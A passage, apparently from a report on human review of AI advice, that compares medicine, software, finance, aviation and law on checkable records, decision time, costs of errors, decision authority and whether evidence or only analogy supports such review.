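Law and software seem better places than an emergency department to try case-by-case review, because a lawyer usually has days to check an objection before filing a brief, and a developer can often check one by running a test. Finance and aviation offer ways to test the reviewer and the organisation around it. In the table's last column, "evidence" means researchers have measured the practice on AI systems or their output, and "analogy" means the case for using it in clinical review rests only on resemblance.

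| Field | Checkable records | Time before action | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Person with authority to decide | Evidence or analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Patient records and drug references, often incomplete | Seconds to days | Injury or death | Delay, clinicians' time, loss of correct advice | Doctor or pharmacist | Evidence of fewer errors in Nairobi clinics, but no clear improvement in patients' health |
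| Software | Code that developers can run against tests | Minutes to weeks | From a minor fault to a serious breakdown | Computing time, needless changes | Developer who approves the change | Evidence of modest gains in writing code and mixed results in reviewing it |
| Finance | Security logs, and model estimates that banks can compare with later outcomes | Months for a test of a bank or model | Theft, bad loans, interrupted services | Staff time, needless changes to a sound model | Senior managers, with regulators overseeing threat-led tests | Analogy: the tests cover institutions and models, not single decisions |
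| Aviation | Simulated encounters with known outcomes | Months in development, seconds in flight | Collision | Needless manoeuvre, less trust in later warnings | Regulator before approval, pilot in flight | Evidence that stress testing can be used on language models; analogy for clinical review |
| Law | Published decisions, some only in commercial databases | Usually days or weeks | Penalty, lost case, wrong ruling | Minutes or hours of a lawyer's time | Lawyer before filing, judge afterwards | Evidence that AI reviewers catch planted errors, but none that court rulings improve |
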